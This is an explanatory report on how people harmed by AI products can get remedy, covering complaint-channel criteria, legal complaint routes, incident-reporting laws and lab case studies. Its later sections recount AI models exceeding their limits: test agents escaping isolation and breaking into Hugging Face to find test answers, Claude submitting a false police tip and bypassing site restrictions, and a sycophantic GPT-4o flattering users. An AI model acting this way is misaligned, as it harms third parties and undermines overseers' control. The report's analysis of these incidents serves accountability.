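California's AI Transparency Act covers fewer kinds of content but is more useful for tracing. Lawmakers passed it in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users and are available in California. These companies must offer a free public detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems make. As far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must contain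 the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier.

That is much more than Claude's text watermark contains. The lab could use the version to identify which model to replay, and the time and identifier to help find the right log. But the Act doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help the victim of a defamatory article. Companies that break the Act face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Only public authorities can sue for the penalty, and the harmed person has no claim to the money.

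More of the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Websites that offer AI systems for download must not knowingly provide ones that lack the required disclosures, which could narrow the open-weight gap a little. Large online platforms must check for standard provenance data and show users what they find. They must also not knowingly strip that data from uploaded files, as far as is technically feasible, so a fake image should more often still have its provenance record when the person it depicts finds it.

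## Running a complaint channel that harmed people can use

Someone who has traced a harm to an AI product still needs somewhere to complain. If the loss is too small to take to court, a complaint channel run by one of the companies involved may be the only realistic option. Principle 31 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights lists eight criteria for judging whether such a channel works.

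### The eight criteria of Principle 31

The criteria are abstract because they have to apply to gold mines as well as software firms. The table lists ways an AI company could meet each one and ways an outsider could check whether it has.

| Criterion | What an AI company could do | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people trust the channel, and someone answers for its fairness | Keep the staff who decide complaints apart from the product team | Find out who appoints and pays those staff |
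| Accessible: people know about it and get help using it | Accept complaints from people without an account, by phone or post as well as online | Try to reach the complaint form without logging in |
| Predictable: the steps, time frames and possible outcomes are clear | Publish a deadline for each step and a list of available remedies | Compare the deadlines with the dates on complainants' letters |
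| Equitable: people have fair access to information, advice and expertise | Share the log of the exchange and pay for independent advice | Ask complainants what they received |
| Transparent: complainants can follow progress, and the public can judge performance | Give each complaint a tracking number and publish yearly figures | See whether the figures include rejections and delays |
| Rights-compatible: outcomes respect international human rights | Match the remedy to the harm and leave the courts open | Read an anonymised sample of settlements |
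| A source of continuous learning: complaints help prevent further harm | Send recurring faults to whoever can fix them | Put the question behind an old complaint to the current model |
| Based on engagement and dialogue: the people affected help shape the channel | Consult groups such as tenants' unions before launch | Ask those groups whether the company changed anything |

The criterion on dialogue applies only to company-run channels. According to its commentary, a company can't legitimately be the subject of a complaint and also decide the outcome alone. If talks fail, an independent third party should decide. This criterion is probably the hardest of the eight for a lab to accept.

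Most of the criteria concern the process rather than what people get from it. A company could answer every letter on time and still reject every complaint. The yearly figures should therefore include outcomes, and *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) offers useful headings that separate restitution and compensation for the person from repairs to the AI system, changes in policy, and cases where nothing substantial changed. Under those headings, a company couldn't count a software update as a remedy for the person who complained. There is some reason to expect this confusion, since *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) found that most responses to AI harm stop at acknowledging it or working out who was responsible, and significantly fewer include a remedy.

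### From complaint to decision

The Guiding Principles don't prescribe a procedure. The one below applies the criteria to an AI product, with deadlines that are only suggestions.

1. The company accepts a complaint from anyone who may have suffered harm, whether or not they used the product.
2. Within two working days, it acknowledges the complaint and gives the person a reference number and a named contact.
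3. On the same day, it stops the deletion of its own records and tells the other companies in the chain to do the same.
4. It sends the complaint to each company whose work may have mattered, and each one replies within two weeks.
5. Someone outside the product team decides the complaint and gives written reasons.
6. A person who disagrees can appeal to a body that the companies don't control.
7. Three months later, the company checks that the remedy arrived and that the fault hasn't returned.

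The third step can't be delayed until the fourth. Suppose the tenant in the invented case complained after 28 days and the charity took a week to pass the complaint on. A lab that deletes conversations after 30 days would have lost its copy by then, even though the tenant had complained before that deadline.

Even if a policy opens the channel to non-users, a form that requires an account, a link to the conversation or a screenshot shuts out the tenant, who has none of these. The form should require only a description of the harm, a rough date and a way to reply, and the company should then search for the record itself. *Toward Empowering AI Governance with Redress Mechanisms* similarly argues that redress must be attainable for everyone AI systems harm.

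Some people won't complain because they don't know AI was involved. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights' *Artificial intelligence procurement and deployment* (2025) treats this lack of transparency as a key obstacle to remedy and recommends that governments create ways to notify people when AI systems affect their rights. The report covers organisations that buy and use AI, not those that develop it, so its findings apply more directly to the charity than to the lab. A line at the bottom of the charity's advice letters, saying that staff used an AI assistant and explaining how to complain, would probably be enough.

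The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights also found that people struggle to document and quantify AI harms, and that existing complaint bodies often lack money and enforcement powers. It recommends shifting the burden of proof to companies and public authorities. The shift could be partial, to limit false claims such as blaming a chatbot for a deadline it had nothing to do with. The tenant could still have to show that the charity gave the advice and that the loss followed, while the companies would have to explain what happened inside the product. If the companies had deleted the log, they couldn't use the missing evidence against the tenant.

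The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights suggests that companies adapt existing complaint channels, so they may not need to build new ones. Its example is Accenture, a consulting firm with a procedure for staff and others to raise concerns about AI. The example comes from another organisation's submission, and the Working Group's report doesn't give the number of complaints or their results, so the example doesn't show that the procedure works.

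Meta's Oversight Board is a possible model for the appeal. The Board, a group of 20 outside experts, makes binding decisions on whether individual pieces of content stay up, according to its *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026). Meta must respond to the Board's broader policy recommendations but doesn't have to follow them. The Board doesn't rule on whether Meta should pay anyone, but a lab could give a similar body the power to decide on compensation.

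### Who should be the single point of contact

Companies can easily pass a complaint about an AI product from one to another. The UN report describes how Spain's football league contested a fine over biometric checks in stadiums by arguing that it was not responsible for processing the data. A regulator can pursue such a dispute, but a tenant who has lost $12,000 may give up after the second or third referral.

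BSR proposed a single point of contact to prevent this. The contact would also tell the harmed person what each company is doing, and BSR says it will usually be the company that deals directly with that person. Ranking Digital Rights, which assesses technology companies' policies, takes a similar approach to consumer chatbots and image generators in its *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI*. If a remedy requires contacting the company behind the model, the service should do this for the user. The standards also call for a way to track reports. But their provision on remedy covers harm to users' rights, so it would need widening to cover someone like the tenant.

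In the tenant case, BSR's rule points to the charity. The tenant already knows the caseworker, and the charity holds the case notes and knows which software firm sold it the assistant. But the charity lacks the technical knowledge to explain what went wrong inside the assistant, beyond a very small part, and it may owe part of the money itself. A small charity could be tempted to blame the software or to settle quickly and quietly.

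This is a good reason to have different people coordinate the complaint and decide it. The charity can receive the complaint, protect the evidence and press the software firm and the lab for answers, but somebody independent should decide the complaint if the four parties can't agree. If the charity does nothing for two weeks, the software firm or the lab should accept the complaint directly from the tenant.

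The charity will struggle to get answers unless its contract requires them. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights suggests that buyers use their business relationships to get AI providers to cooperate in remedying harm, and that they band together when one buyer has too little influence. A single housing charity has little bargaining power with a large lab, but 50 of them could probably get a term requiring the software firm to answer complaints within two weeks. The firm could then seek a similar term from the lab.

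Complaints also need to reach companies further up the supply chain, even when nobody is seeking money. BSR recommends that software firms build easy reporting tools for deployers, users and others, and that deployers regularly report problems to those firms. The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, lists end-user reporting as one of four priority safeguards for products that other companies build on a lab's model. If such reports had reached the software firm in the tenant case, it might have replaced its outdated rules before the tenant asked for help.

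BSR's rule works less well for people who never dealt with any of the companies. Someone who has traced a false accusation to Claude through its watermark can name only the lab. The lab should then be that person's contact until it has identified the deployer.

### What the labs' existing channels can do

Large AI companies already receive many kinds of complaint, but most of their channels serve another purpose.

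| Channel | Main purpose | What a successful complaint usually achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback button | Improving the product | Possibly a better answer for later users |
| Content report | Finding illegal or harmful material | Removal of the material or action against an account |
| Account appeal | Correcting a wrongful suspension | The user gets the account back |
| Privacy request | Giving people control over personal data | Access, correction or deletion |
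| Security bounty | Finding technical weaknesses | A payment to the researcher who found one |

Two of these can provide a real but narrow remedy. Restoring an account is restitution for a user the company wrongly suspended, and deleting personal data may be most of what someone wants after a privacy breach. A security bounty pays the person who found the flaw, not anyone it harmed, and none of the five suits a tenant who wants $12,000 back.

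OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page covers content reports, moderation decisions and appeals. On its *UK Online Safety Act* page, OpenAI promises to investigate reports of illegal or harmful content. Users can also report a GPT (a customised version of ChatGPT) through a menu inside the product. OpenAI has a separate form for trademark disputes over GPTs, so a trademark owner has a clearer route than a person who relied on a GPT's bad advice.

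The other labs have similar collections of forms. Anthropic takes reports of harmful output and appeals against account suspensions, and Google accepts legal complaints about Gemini's output. Meta has the Oversight Board for content on its social networks. People can report Grok's images on X, but if the claims in Al-Khatahtbeh's lawsuit are true, a complaint can look resolved to the person who made it when it isn't.

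#### A test of OpenAI's reporting system

A promise to investigate does little for harmed people if nobody replies. In October 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of ChatGPT's reporting system, *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, which found that 95% of its reports of harmful content went unanswered. *ChatGPT's reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns* (Brandstätter, 2025) describes the work as field research.

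Twenty reports is a small sample, so even if they were typical, the true share without a reply could plausibly be anywhere from 75% to almost 100%. The reports also came from campaigners, not people seeking a remedy for a loss, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. The lack of a reply doesn't prove that OpenAI ignored the reports, because it could have used them to change the model without telling anyone. That would still fail the transparency criterion, which requires a company to keep complainants informed.

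#### What the rankings measure

Two rankings come close to assessing complaint channels, but neither does so fully. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Two researchers scored each indicator independently, agreeing 89.4% of the time, and the companies could then respond. IBM came first with 95 points, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. The average was about 41, down 17 points from the year before, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). OpenAI's score fell by 14 points and Meta's by 29, though stricter indicators may explain some of the change.

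Only one of the 100 indicators in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index concerns feedback, and a company meets it by disclosing how users can submit feedback and summarising what they submit. No indicator covers remedy, and the 2025 edition replaced earlier indicators on appeals against a company's enforcement of its usage policy. A reader can therefore learn a good deal from IBM's score of 95 about its openness, but almost nothing about what happens to someone its models harm. Anthropic and xAI submitted no reports, so the researchers had to rely on public documents for those companies.

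The other ranking covers appeals and remedy but omits several of the labs, including OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2025, Ranking Digital Rights assessed 14 large technology companies on more than 300 aspects of policy, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Ranking Digital Rights Index* (2025). Altiorem's *Ranking digital rights* reports scores of 50% for Microsoft, 49% for Alphabet (Google's parent company) and 47% for Meta. X had lost 14.62 points since 2022, the largest fall in Ranking Digital Rights' *Score changes since 2022*.

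Access Now, a digital rights group, used the results to press each company on one weakness. It told Meta to extend its remedy channels to all violations of freedom of expression, accept privacy complaints from users, and let people on Messenger and WhatsApp appeal moderation decisions. Meta pointed to its existing options and argued that encrypted messaging raises different problems from public platforms. By 20 October, only Meta and Microsoft had replied.

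Both rankings rely heavily on what companies disclose. A better test of remedy would be to follow a few hundred real complaints from start to finish and record how many people received something, how much they got and how long it took.

### Complaint routes that the law creates

#### The EU's Digital Services Act

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online platforms must let users challenge moderation decisions, including refusals to remove content they reported. Users have at least six months to complain, and platforms can't use software alone to decide complaints. Users who are still dissatisfied can go to a certified dispute body outside the company.

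Those bodies can't impose a decision, as the dating company Match Group tells its users in *European Union Digital Services Act (DSA) Dispute Resolution Options*. According to Dawn, one of them, Appeals Centre Europe in Dublin, has complained that Facebook, Instagram and TikTok often stalled and that YouTube was particularly uncooperative. A lab that copied this arrangement voluntarily should at least promise to follow the decisions.

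The Digital Services Act now covers part of ChatGPT more strictly. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission classed ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) lists the resulting duties for its search function, which has 159.1 million users: risk assessments, risk reduction measures, independent audits, data access and transparency reports. OpenAI has four months to comply, according to Outlook Business' *ChatGPT Enters EU's Tougher Digital Rulebook*.

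These duties may prevent harm, but they don't give a harmed person a new way to make a claim. The rules on internal complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, not search engines. Parts of ChatGPT, such as the GPTs that people share publicly, might also count as an online platform, but the designation doesn't settle that.

#### The EU's AI Act

Article 85 of the AI Act lets people complain to a supervisory authority, but *The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (2025) notes that the Act provides no redress mechanism for individuals. The EU's AI Office handles these complaints only for certain systems, mainly those whose developer also made the underlying model and those within very large platforms or search engines. A complaint about the housing assistant would go to a national authority because different companies made the model and the product.

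Companies that build on a lab's model have their own complaint route under Article 89(2). The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) explains that they can allege a breach of the lab's duties, including its duty to give them certain information about the model. That information has to help them understand the model's limitations, so if the tenant case took place in the EU, the software firm could argue that the lab should have disclosed the reports of wrong legal deadlines.

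The firm might hesitate, though. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, it must give its name, the lab can see the file when it defends itself, and the Commission keeps personal data for ten years after closing the case. Few small firms will want to file a complaint against a supplier they can't easily replace. People who work with a lab can report it anonymously through a whistleblower tool, but the tenant can't use that either.

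#### The Take It Down Act

In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 lets people demand that a platform remove a sexual image of them published without their consent, including an AI-made one. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and must make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. Platforms had until May 2026 to set up the procedure, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces it.

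The short deadline suits this harm because every extra day lets more people see and copy the picture. Two days would be too short for the tenant's complaint, which requires replaying a model and weighing three companies' conduct. The Act also applies mainly to services that host users' content, so it can cover the social network on which an image appears, but probably not a separate app that only made it. Removal doesn't compensate anyone, and critics worry that platforms will remove lawful images because they have too little time to check each request.

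#### National Contact Points

National Contact Points cover a much wider range of harms. People can complain to one without being the company's customer or showing that the company broke a law. A case can easily take a year, and the company may refuse mediation.

In 2013, Privacy International and other groups complained to the UK's Contact Point that Gamma International had supplied spyware that Bahrain's government used against activists. The Contact Point couldn't confirm the supply, but it criticised the company for lacking adequate human rights policies and due diligence. Similarly, people who complain about a lab might fail to prove how one customer used the model and still get a public finding that the lab's precautions were poor.

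| Route | Who can use it | Best likely result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU platform dispute body | Users challenging a moderation decision | A recommendation to remove or restore content | The platform can ignore it |
| AI Act, Article 85 | People and organisations | An investigation | No redress for the complainant |
| AI Act, Article 89(2) | Companies building on a lab's model | An investigation of the lab | Closed to the harmed person |
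| Take It Down Act | People shown in sexual images | Removal within 48 hours | No compensation |
| National Contact Point | Anyone with a legitimate interest | Mediation or a critical public statement | It can't order payment |

None of these routes can force a company to pay the tenant. The tenant gets paid only if a company agrees to pay through its own channel or a court orders it to.

### Barrick's remedy programme at the Porgera mine

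A company that pays through its own channel may attach conditions. The best-known warning comes from Porgera, a gold mine in Papua New Guinea where security guards had raped local women. In 2012, the mine's Canadian owner, Barrick Gold, set up a programme to compensate women the guards had assaulted. An outside organisation assessed the claims, and 119 women accepted packages. After a top-up in 2015, each had received about 50,000 kina (very roughly $20,000).

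In return, the women had to waive their right to sue the company over the assaults. MiningWatch Canada and other critics objected that women in a very weak position were giving up their best means of pressure, and that the packages were too small for what they had suffered. Human rights clinics at Columbia and Harvard found that the women had too little involvement in designing the programme. Eleven women with lawyers from EarthRights International reached a separate settlement on confidential terms, and the other women received the top-up afterwards.

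Barrick replied that settlements normally include such waivers, that the women had access to independent legal advice, and that the waivers did not prevent criminal cases. In a 2013 opinion, OHCHR found that the Guiding Principles don't ban waivers outright, but that companies should presume against them in such programmes.

Barrick had a point about finality. A company may be less willing to pay quickly if the same person can sue it the next day, and women in Porgera had little chance of winning in court without help. But subtracting the earlier sum from any later award is a less drastic way to prevent double payment. The sequence of events also weakens Barrick's case, because the women who could credibly threaten to sue seem to have improved the terms for those who had given up that right.

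A wrong court deadline is a far less serious harm than rape, but a waiver could cause a similar problem in the tenant case. Suppose the charity offered the tenant $3,000 within a week if they promised not to make a claim against the charity, the software firm or the lab. The tenant might accept because they needed the money for rent. They would then have given up the other $9,000 of their loss before learning about the firm's outdated rules or the reports the lab had received, and so without knowing who else was at fault.

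The charity could make the same payment without a waiver and count it towards whatever it later owes. If it insists on a waiver, the waiver should cover only claims against the charity, and before signing, the tenant should see the evidence and get advice from a lawyer the charity didn't choose.

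## What AI labs do after an incident

Labs sometimes discover harm through a security alert or a search of old records before anyone complains. The people affected may not know about it, and whether they find out depends largely on what the lab does next.

In the three real incidents below, the lab both made and ran the model. No fine-tuner or outside deployer was involved, so the incidents are a fair test of what a lab does for harmed people when it can't refer them to someone else.

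### From the first alert to prevention

The most detailed public accounts of incident handling come from the labs' reports on their own failures in 2026. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI published a technical report with a plan for future incidents. That plan and Anthropic's reports suggest roughly this sequence:

| Step | What the lab does | Where harmed people come in |
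|---|---|---|
| Detection | Monitoring software or an employee notices odd behaviour | Only if they report it themselves |
| Triage | On-call staff judge how serious it is and who must respond | Nowhere |
| Containment | Staff stop the task, cut off network access or withdraw the model | They benefit if the harm is still going on |
| Root-cause analysis | Engineers work out why it happened | They may hold evidence the lab needs |
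| Notice | The lab tells authorities and affected organisations | They learn of the harm, if the lab decides to tell them |
| Public report | The lab publishes an account | They can read it, like anyone else |
| Prevention | The lab changes its training, monitoring or security | Mostly other people benefit |

No step involves asking what the harmed people lost or offering to remedy the loss. The part of OpenAI's plan that assigns decision-making roles mentions these people only in the phrase "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate".

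The plan is much more exact about stopping a model. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also working on a way to end an evaluation if nobody answers the page. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that acts without waiting for staff. If a model aggressively tries to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

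These systems look for agents that break out of their limits. A model that gave someone the wrong court deadline would probably trigger none of them, because it would only be answering a question.

### What the law requires labs to report

Four sets of rules matter most, and they differ in what they cover and how quickly a company must act.

| Rule | What the company must report | To whom | Deadline |
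|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Critical safety incidents involving frontier models | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Safety incidents involving frontier models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that one occurred |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents involving general-purpose models with systemic risk | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
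| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Serious incidents involving high-risk systems | The national market surveillance authority | Usually 15 days, 10 after a death, 2 for the most widespread or disruptive incidents |

#### California and New York

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. It defines a critical safety incident narrowly. The definition covers death or bodily injury after a theft of model weights or a loss of control, and harm resulting from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death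 or serious injury.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Amendments in 2026 moved it closer to California's law and set a start date of 1 January 2027, so its 72-hour deadline doesn't bind anyone yet.

#### The European Union

The duty in Article 55 has applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since August 2026. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it puts numbers on "without undue delay". A lab that has signed the relevant chapter should send a first report within:

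- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights.

It should then send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Article 73 will matter little for now, because the EU has postponed the main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

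#### What harmed people get from these rules

None of these rules requires a lab to tell the harmed person anything or to pay them, and any fines go to public authorities. Under the EU code, the lab's report should identify the harm and the victim or affected group, so EU officials may learn about a person's loss while that person doesn't know an AI model was involved. California lets members of the public report incidents but exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a harmed person can't use that law to get the lab's report as evidence.

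An incident report may describe security flaws that have not been fixed. This is a reason to keep the report confidential, but not to withhold information from the harmed person about their own case. Data protection law shows that a duty to inform them is workable. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a company whose data breach puts people at high risk must usually tell them as well as the regulator.

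The reporting deadlines also start only when a lab discovers the incident or learns that its model played a part. A lab that overlooks an incident for three months misses no deadline in those months, so these rules give it little reason to look harder.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. It flattered users, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In one widely shared exchange, it praised a user who claimed to have stopped taking medication.

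OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. Restoring the earlier version took about a day. OpenAI published a short explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May.

In the fuller account, OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal seems to have weakened another that had limited flattery. The update did well in standard tests, and most users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision. The testers' doubts matter for remedy because they suggest OpenAI had at least a weak warning.

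No one can say how many people the update harmed. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, and most of them probably experienced nothing worse than excessive flattery. A few may have left a job or stopped a treatment after the model encouraged them to, and restoring the old model would not have reversed those decisions.

OpenAI told the public about the fault but did not announce any payments or any search for people who had been hurt. Searching private conversations for signs of harm would have raised serious privacy problems. However, OpenAI could have shown a notice in ChatGPT to everyone who had used the faulty version, advising them to reconsider any important decision that version had encouraged. This would have taken little effort and would not have required reading any conversations.

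### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. It had switched off some safeguards to measure their full ability and tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how the models got out anyway and attacked other companies' systems, mainly to find answers to the test. An internal research model did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI's customers also use, took part.

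| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–7 July | After an outage, OpenAI finds that agents had taken over an internal server, rebuilds it and resumes the tests |
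| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

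OpenAI told Hugging Face the same day it made the connection, and told the public a day later. The EU code's five-day deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach would have run until 25 July, and the 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 until 4 August, if either set of rules covered the incident. That is debatable, because nobody was physically hurt and SB 53's deception clause excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Arguably, though, OpenAI had designed this test to provoke hacking, but not an attack on its own controls.

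The delay before that is harder to defend. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlighted the alert of 27 June, two weeks before agents reached Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded faster to some early signals. It also found that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in, if it had been running then. OpenAI already monitored many training runs this way, but not these evaluations.

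In a later test, the software and instructions used in the production version of ChatGPT cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI had left protections off to find out what the models could do at their worst, which made secure isolation and close monitoring more important. Under OHCHR's test, OpenAI at least contributed to the harm, because it didn't take reasonable steps that were available. Hugging Face's own security flaws and the passwords its users had left exposed online also played a part, but they don't remove OpenAI's duty to help remedy the harm.

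#### What Hugging Face had to repair

According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied a small amount of private data into a public dataset.

Hugging Face had to do much of the repair work itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company closed the security holes, rebuilt compromised machines, replaced credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. The company also reported the attack to law enforcement, advised its users to replace their access tokens and apologised to them for any disruption.

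Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. The attacking models, by contrast, had run with reduced safeguards. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and went through more than 17,000 recorded events. Its investigation turned up OpenAI's server name, which helped establish who was responsible.

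OpenAI helped Hugging Face by adding it to a programme that gives security teams wider access to OpenAI's models and by contributing to Hugging Face's own review of the incident, according to OpenAI's (2026) updates to its first announcement.

The agents had also used accounts on four other services and taken over a test application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal. OpenAI promised to notify the owners of the affected services directly, but the people whose accounts the agents used may depend on those services to pass the message on.

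#### The request for $100 million in computing power

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the full records of what its agents had done, rather than suing immediately. He also asked for $100 million in computing power so that Hugging Face's community could build cyber defences, as The Next Web's *Hugging Face is billing OpenAI $100mn for hacking it* reports.

The money would mainly have helped prevent future attacks, including on other organisations. Delangue did not base the sum on Hugging Face's losses, so this is not ordinary compensation. A smaller claim for staff time, forensic work and replacement machines would have been easier to justify and harder for OpenAI to refuse.

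By the end of July, OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's August reports quote short passages from the agents' messages and reasoning, which partly meets the request for records. The reports mention no payment, and none had become public by early December. California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on an exercise in which it had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. Claude filled in and submitted the tip form as though it might know something about a killing.

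Philadelphia police did not know about the false homicide tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). That was 81 days after Claude submitted it. The police then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They described a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident and called it "unacceptable", according to One News Page's *Anthropic AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026).

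The harm was therefore small, but Anthropic was lucky, since the spam label came from the tip site's side. If a detective had followed up the tip, it could have wasted police time, raised a grieving family's hopes or cast suspicion on an innocent person. Anthropic's warning would have come too late to prevent any such harm during those 81 days.

The tip was one of several incidents that Anthropic described in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026. In others, Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, or accessed data that the owner had put behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to persistence, meaning Claude worked around a restriction when it should have stopped.

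Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government, and Anthropic notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names makes it difficult for outsiders to check the claim about minimal impact.

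*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic changed its training to make such behaviour less likely and cut off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic representatives also met Philadelphia police officials, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026). No payment has become public.

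None of the incident laws described above seems to have required Anthropic to disclose the false tip, and the police would probably never have found out without its report. A lab that publishes such incidents gets bad headlines it might have avoided by keeping quiet. Anthropic deserves credit for the disclosure, but the disclosure doesn't excuse the delay. Delay had also been a problem in its earlier security incidents. Anthropic had told all the affected parties by September 2026, but one of them had been involved since January.

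### Comparing the responses with the five forms of remedy

| Form of remedy | GPT-4o update | Hugging Face break-in | False police tip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restitution | Users got the earlier model back, but nobody reversed the decisions it had influenced | Little from OpenAI; Hugging Face rebuilt its own systems | Little to restore, because the tip never reached investigators |
| Compensation | None announced | None announced | None announced |
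| Rehabilitation | None announced | Not relevant in the usual sense, though OpenAI gave security help | Not needed, as far as is known |
| Satisfaction | A public admission of the mistake | A detailed account and an admission that it "should never have occurred" | A public report and a meeting with police |
| Guarantee of non-repetition | New tests for sycophancy | Better isolation, monitoring and alerts | Changed training and no live web access in internal evaluations |

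The labs did best on the last two forms. OpenAI's account of the break-in is unusually thorough and includes the missed warnings as well as the clever attacks. The changes OpenAI promised are specific enough for an outsider to ask later whether it made them. But OpenAI failed to act on earlier warnings, so its promises would be worth more if an independent auditor checked them.

None of these incidents led to compensation, though this matters more in some cases than in others. Philadelphia's police may have lost only a few hours, so an apology seems about right. Hugging Face had obvious costs. GPT-4o's users are the hardest case, because some may have suffered serious losses and nobody knows which ones.

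### The labs' reasons for fixing first

The labs can reasonably argue that a technical fix should come before anything else. OpenAI replaced the faulty version of GPT-4o for hundreds of millions of people in about a day. Investigating individual losses would have taken months, and every extra day with the faulty model could have caused more. Early in an incident, a lab may also not know whom it has harmed. OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until nine days after they reached Hugging Face's production systems.

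This justifies doing the repair first, but not stopping there. Engineers can withdraw the model, and other staff can contact the people it harmed.

Labs also worry that an early admission will be used against them in court. The risk is real, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that publishing a detailed account doesn't prevent a lab from being sued. A lab may respond by publishing less, which would leave harmed people with even less evidence. OpenAI says that outside lawyers hired some of the experts who investigated the break-in. This is common after a security breach, and in the United States it can help a company withhold parts of the investigation from its opponents in a lawsuit.

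Fear of litigation doesn't explain the lack of payments very well. In American courts, a company's public statements can generally be used against it, but an offer to settle a disputed claim generally can't be used to prove that it was liable, and later repairs usually can't be used to prove negligence. OpenAI therefore took a bigger legal risk by publishing its mistakes than it would have by offering to settle with Hugging Face.

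A more likely reason is that one payment invites other claims. According to TechSpot, Delangue's requests could have set expectations for later incidents. A lab with hundreds of millions of users has reason to worry about that. It could limit the risk by reimbursing only documented costs and saying in advance which kinds of incident qualify.

### What the sequence would do for the tenant

Suppose the lab in the tenant case finally investigates the reports of wrong legal deadlines, corrects the model, tests it and publishes a short note about the error. This would be a decent response compared with those in the real cases. No incident law would clearly require more, since a $12,000 loss is far below California's thresholds and probably not serious enough to meet the EU's.

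The tenant would get nothing from it and might never see the note. Other tenants might not know they had received a wrong date. If caseworkers had asked the assistant about the same deadline for 40 tenants, it would have given a wrong answer for about 36 of them, at the invented error rate of 90% from the replay. Some of those tenants might still have time to act.

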